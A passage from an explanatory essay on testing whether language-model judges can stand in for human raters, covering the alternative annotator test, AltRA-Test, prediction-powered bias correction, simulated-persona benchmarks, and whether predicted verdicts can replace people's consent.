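A developer can recruit fewer people by asking each for more ratings, but only up to a point. With $\rho$ at 0.05, the first task needs at least 17 people and the second at least 69 per group, however many replies each person rates. Most of the ethnic groups in DICES are probably too small to reveal a five-point gap. Reusing a few replies causes the same problem, since a thousand verdicts on ten conversations are mostly evidence about those ten.

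### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a much smaller test for deciding whether a model can replace a human rater. It needs at least three people to rate the same 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one rater, say Ruth, and asks whether she or the judge is the better match for the remaining raters on each item. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the judge matches them at least as well as Ruth does, and $\rho^h$ the share on which she matches them at least as well as the judge does. The judge beats Ruth if the data show that

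$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. The test leaves out each of the other raters in turn and corrects for multiple comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of those raters.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the "over 80% agreement" figure that helped make model judges popular. Only three people's ratings were usable for MT-Bench, with about 80 items each. It is hard to demonstrate anything with so few ratings, so the result doesn't show that the models were bad judges of MT-Bench.

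They also prove that the judge that does best on the test always returns the majority's answer for choices between labels and the average for numerical ratings. Suppose Ruth and Ines accept every reply in a set and Tom rejects every one. A judge that always accepts will tie with Ruth, because both agree with Ines and disagree with Tom. It also ties with Ines and easily beats Tom. It therefore passes with the best possible result while being wrong about Tom's verdict every time.

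For subjective questions, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to minority opinions. Another of their variants, for cases with only one expert, comes closer to testing individual fidelity. It compares how well the judge and a non-expert match the expert. With Tom as the expert, the test shows whether the judge matches his verdicts better than somebody else's ratings do. That is still an easier standard than beating the item mean, which averages many people's ratings.

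*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the procedure for data in which different people rate different items. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement falls. The judge passes if disagreement grows by no more than 10%. For example, if people's agreement is 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge passes as long as agreement doesn't fall below 0.12.

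Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed the test in 71 of the 201 combinations tried, or 95 when each judge used its best prompting method. About 100 items were often enough to run the test. In 49 of the 71 passing cases, adding the judge increased agreement. More agreement is good if people differ by mistake, but not if they hold different opinions. A stricter version of the test therefore also fails judges that make the ratings too uniform.

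Omar and colleagues also show that a model can pass overall but fail for one group. Four models passed on DICES when the researchers pooled all the raters. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group, and the other three failed with Latinx raters. A failure can mean that there was too little data to show a match, so the three models may still serve Latinx people well, but the overall pass is not evidence that they do.

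Agreement between human raters was below 0.2 on most of the datasets that compare AI outputs. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is that low, because even random answers can pass once it falls below 0.1. The test also can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the human raters.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

When the target is an average, a biased judge can still save some human work. In prediction-powered inference, the judge labels a large set of replies, people label a small random sample, and the researcher uses the sample to correct the judge's bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

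$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of the large set that the judge accepts. For each of the $m$ replies that people also labelled, $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's label and $Y_j$ is the human one, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. If the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 replies, and its acceptance rate on the $m$ replies is ten percentage points higher than people's, the corrected figure is 70%.

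The correction removes the bias on average, but the small sample makes the result uncertain. The variance is roughly

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y - Y)}{m}$$

where $n$ is the size of the large set. The first term soon becomes tiny, so the benefit depends almost entirely on how often the judge and people disagree. Suppose people would accept 70% of replies, they label 400, and three quarters of the judge's errors are wrong acceptances.

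| Judge agrees with people | The 400 human labels are worth as much as |
|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 430 |
| 90% of the time | 800 |
| 95% of the time | 1,460 |

With 80% agreement, then, the judge's 10,000 labels add about as much information as 30 more human ones.

The correction also does not improve predictions for individuals. Zhang and Ma tried several ways of adjusting digital twins' answers with real people's data. Correcting the average for each question removed most of the error in mean personality scores but hardly changed how well the twins told people apart on single questions. Forcing the twins' answers to have the same distribution as people's made the twins worse at telling people apart. The method is therefore suited to release testing, as long as the human sample comes from the replies of the model under test.

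### Why simulated people and other judges can't supply the proof

Because real ratings are expensive, researchers may be tempted to validate a judge on simulated users. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) is a large test of this kind, with 1,586 invented Americans and 317,200 pairs of answers. GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer to each question, then rewrote it to suit the persona. The researchers assumed that the persona would prefer the rewritten answer. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two, it chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time.

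That figure mostly shows that GPT-4 can identify replies that match its own predictions of what such a person wants. If it wrongly predicts that religious people dislike hedging, it will write less hedged replies for them and then choose those replies on their behalf. The test can't reveal this mistake because the people are invented and have no actual preferences to check against.

Castricato and colleagues asked 80 participants to each read one invented profile and choose replies as that person would. GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is chance. This is good evidence that people and GPT-4 interpret a description in similar ways. It is weak evidence that a real person who fits the description would choose the same replies, because the participants and GPT-4 could share the same wrong expectations about that person.

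Another model judge can't settle the matter either. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a reply fits a described personality. On the harder set, each correct match appeared with two near misses, such as a reply written for a different trait. GPT-5.4 scored the correct match above both alternatives only about 45% of the time. According to the paper, judges tend to overrate fluent replies that are out of character. Dividing the question into parts, such as how the speaker relates to the listener, raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 36.5% to 68.2%. But Tom, who is agreeable, may not like a reply even if it perfectly fits the description of an agreeable person.

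Simulated users are still useful for finding faults, since a method that fails on their simple, consistent tastes is unlikely to work on real people. Passing shows only that the method is worth testing on real people.

### Prediction and consent

It is still disputed whether a developer could stop asking people for their verdicts if a judge passed every test and predicted those verdicts as well as people predict their own.

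People can't rate every reply a chatbot writes in training. Without predictions of how people would rate the rest, those ratings will reflect the judgement of the developer, a few contractors or the model's own default. Predicting what rarely recruited people would say could give their views more influence than they have now. It also spares everyone a lot of tedious work.

The main objection is that consent has to be given by the person, and a prediction is only a belief about whether they would give it. A neighbour who knows that Tom would lend him the car still has to ask. People who take part can also reject the question, raise a point that nobody had considered, or change their minds after hearing from someone else, and no rating records these things. A simulation of Tom in the Habermas Machine could criticise a draft statement too, but Tom would never learn that it had done so on his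 behalf.

Much of the disagreement is about why human judgement matters in oversight. If it matters only as evidence about which replies are good for people, a perfect prediction of it would serve just as well. But if people are entitled to some control over systems that affect them, even a perfect prediction doesn't give them any, and it removes the developer's practical reason to consult them. The developer also chooses whose views to predict and how to combine them. Batzner and colleagues cite a warning by Talat and colleagues that such systems can treat the average view as morally correct.

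People accept that doctors ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted, because the patient can't answer. Tom usually can, and the reason for not asking him is that it takes time and money. That seems a good enough reason when the question is how long he likes his replies to be, especially if he can see the profile and correct it. It is a much weaker reason when the question is what an AI system may do to him or refuse to tell him. On those questions, the developer should ask people directly and use predictions to decide which cases to ask about first.

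To judge as Tom would, a model also needs information about Tom. He may agree to rate some replies or give an interview without agreeing to let a model vote in his place, so a developer who plans to use the data that way needs his permission for that too.
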